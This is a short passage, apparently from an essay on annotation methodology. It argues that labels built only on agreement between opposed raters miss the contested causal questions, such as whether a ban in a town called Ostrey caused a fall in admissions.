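The greatest weakness is that opposed raters agree least on the questions where labels are most needed. In the earlier test of grading decisions, a developer who kept only the cases where the annotators were unanimous would have missed the models' largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. In Ostrey, the two sides might well agree on the admission counts and on how mild the second winter was. Labels based on their agreement could teach a model to state those facts, but not whether the ban caused the fall in admissions.
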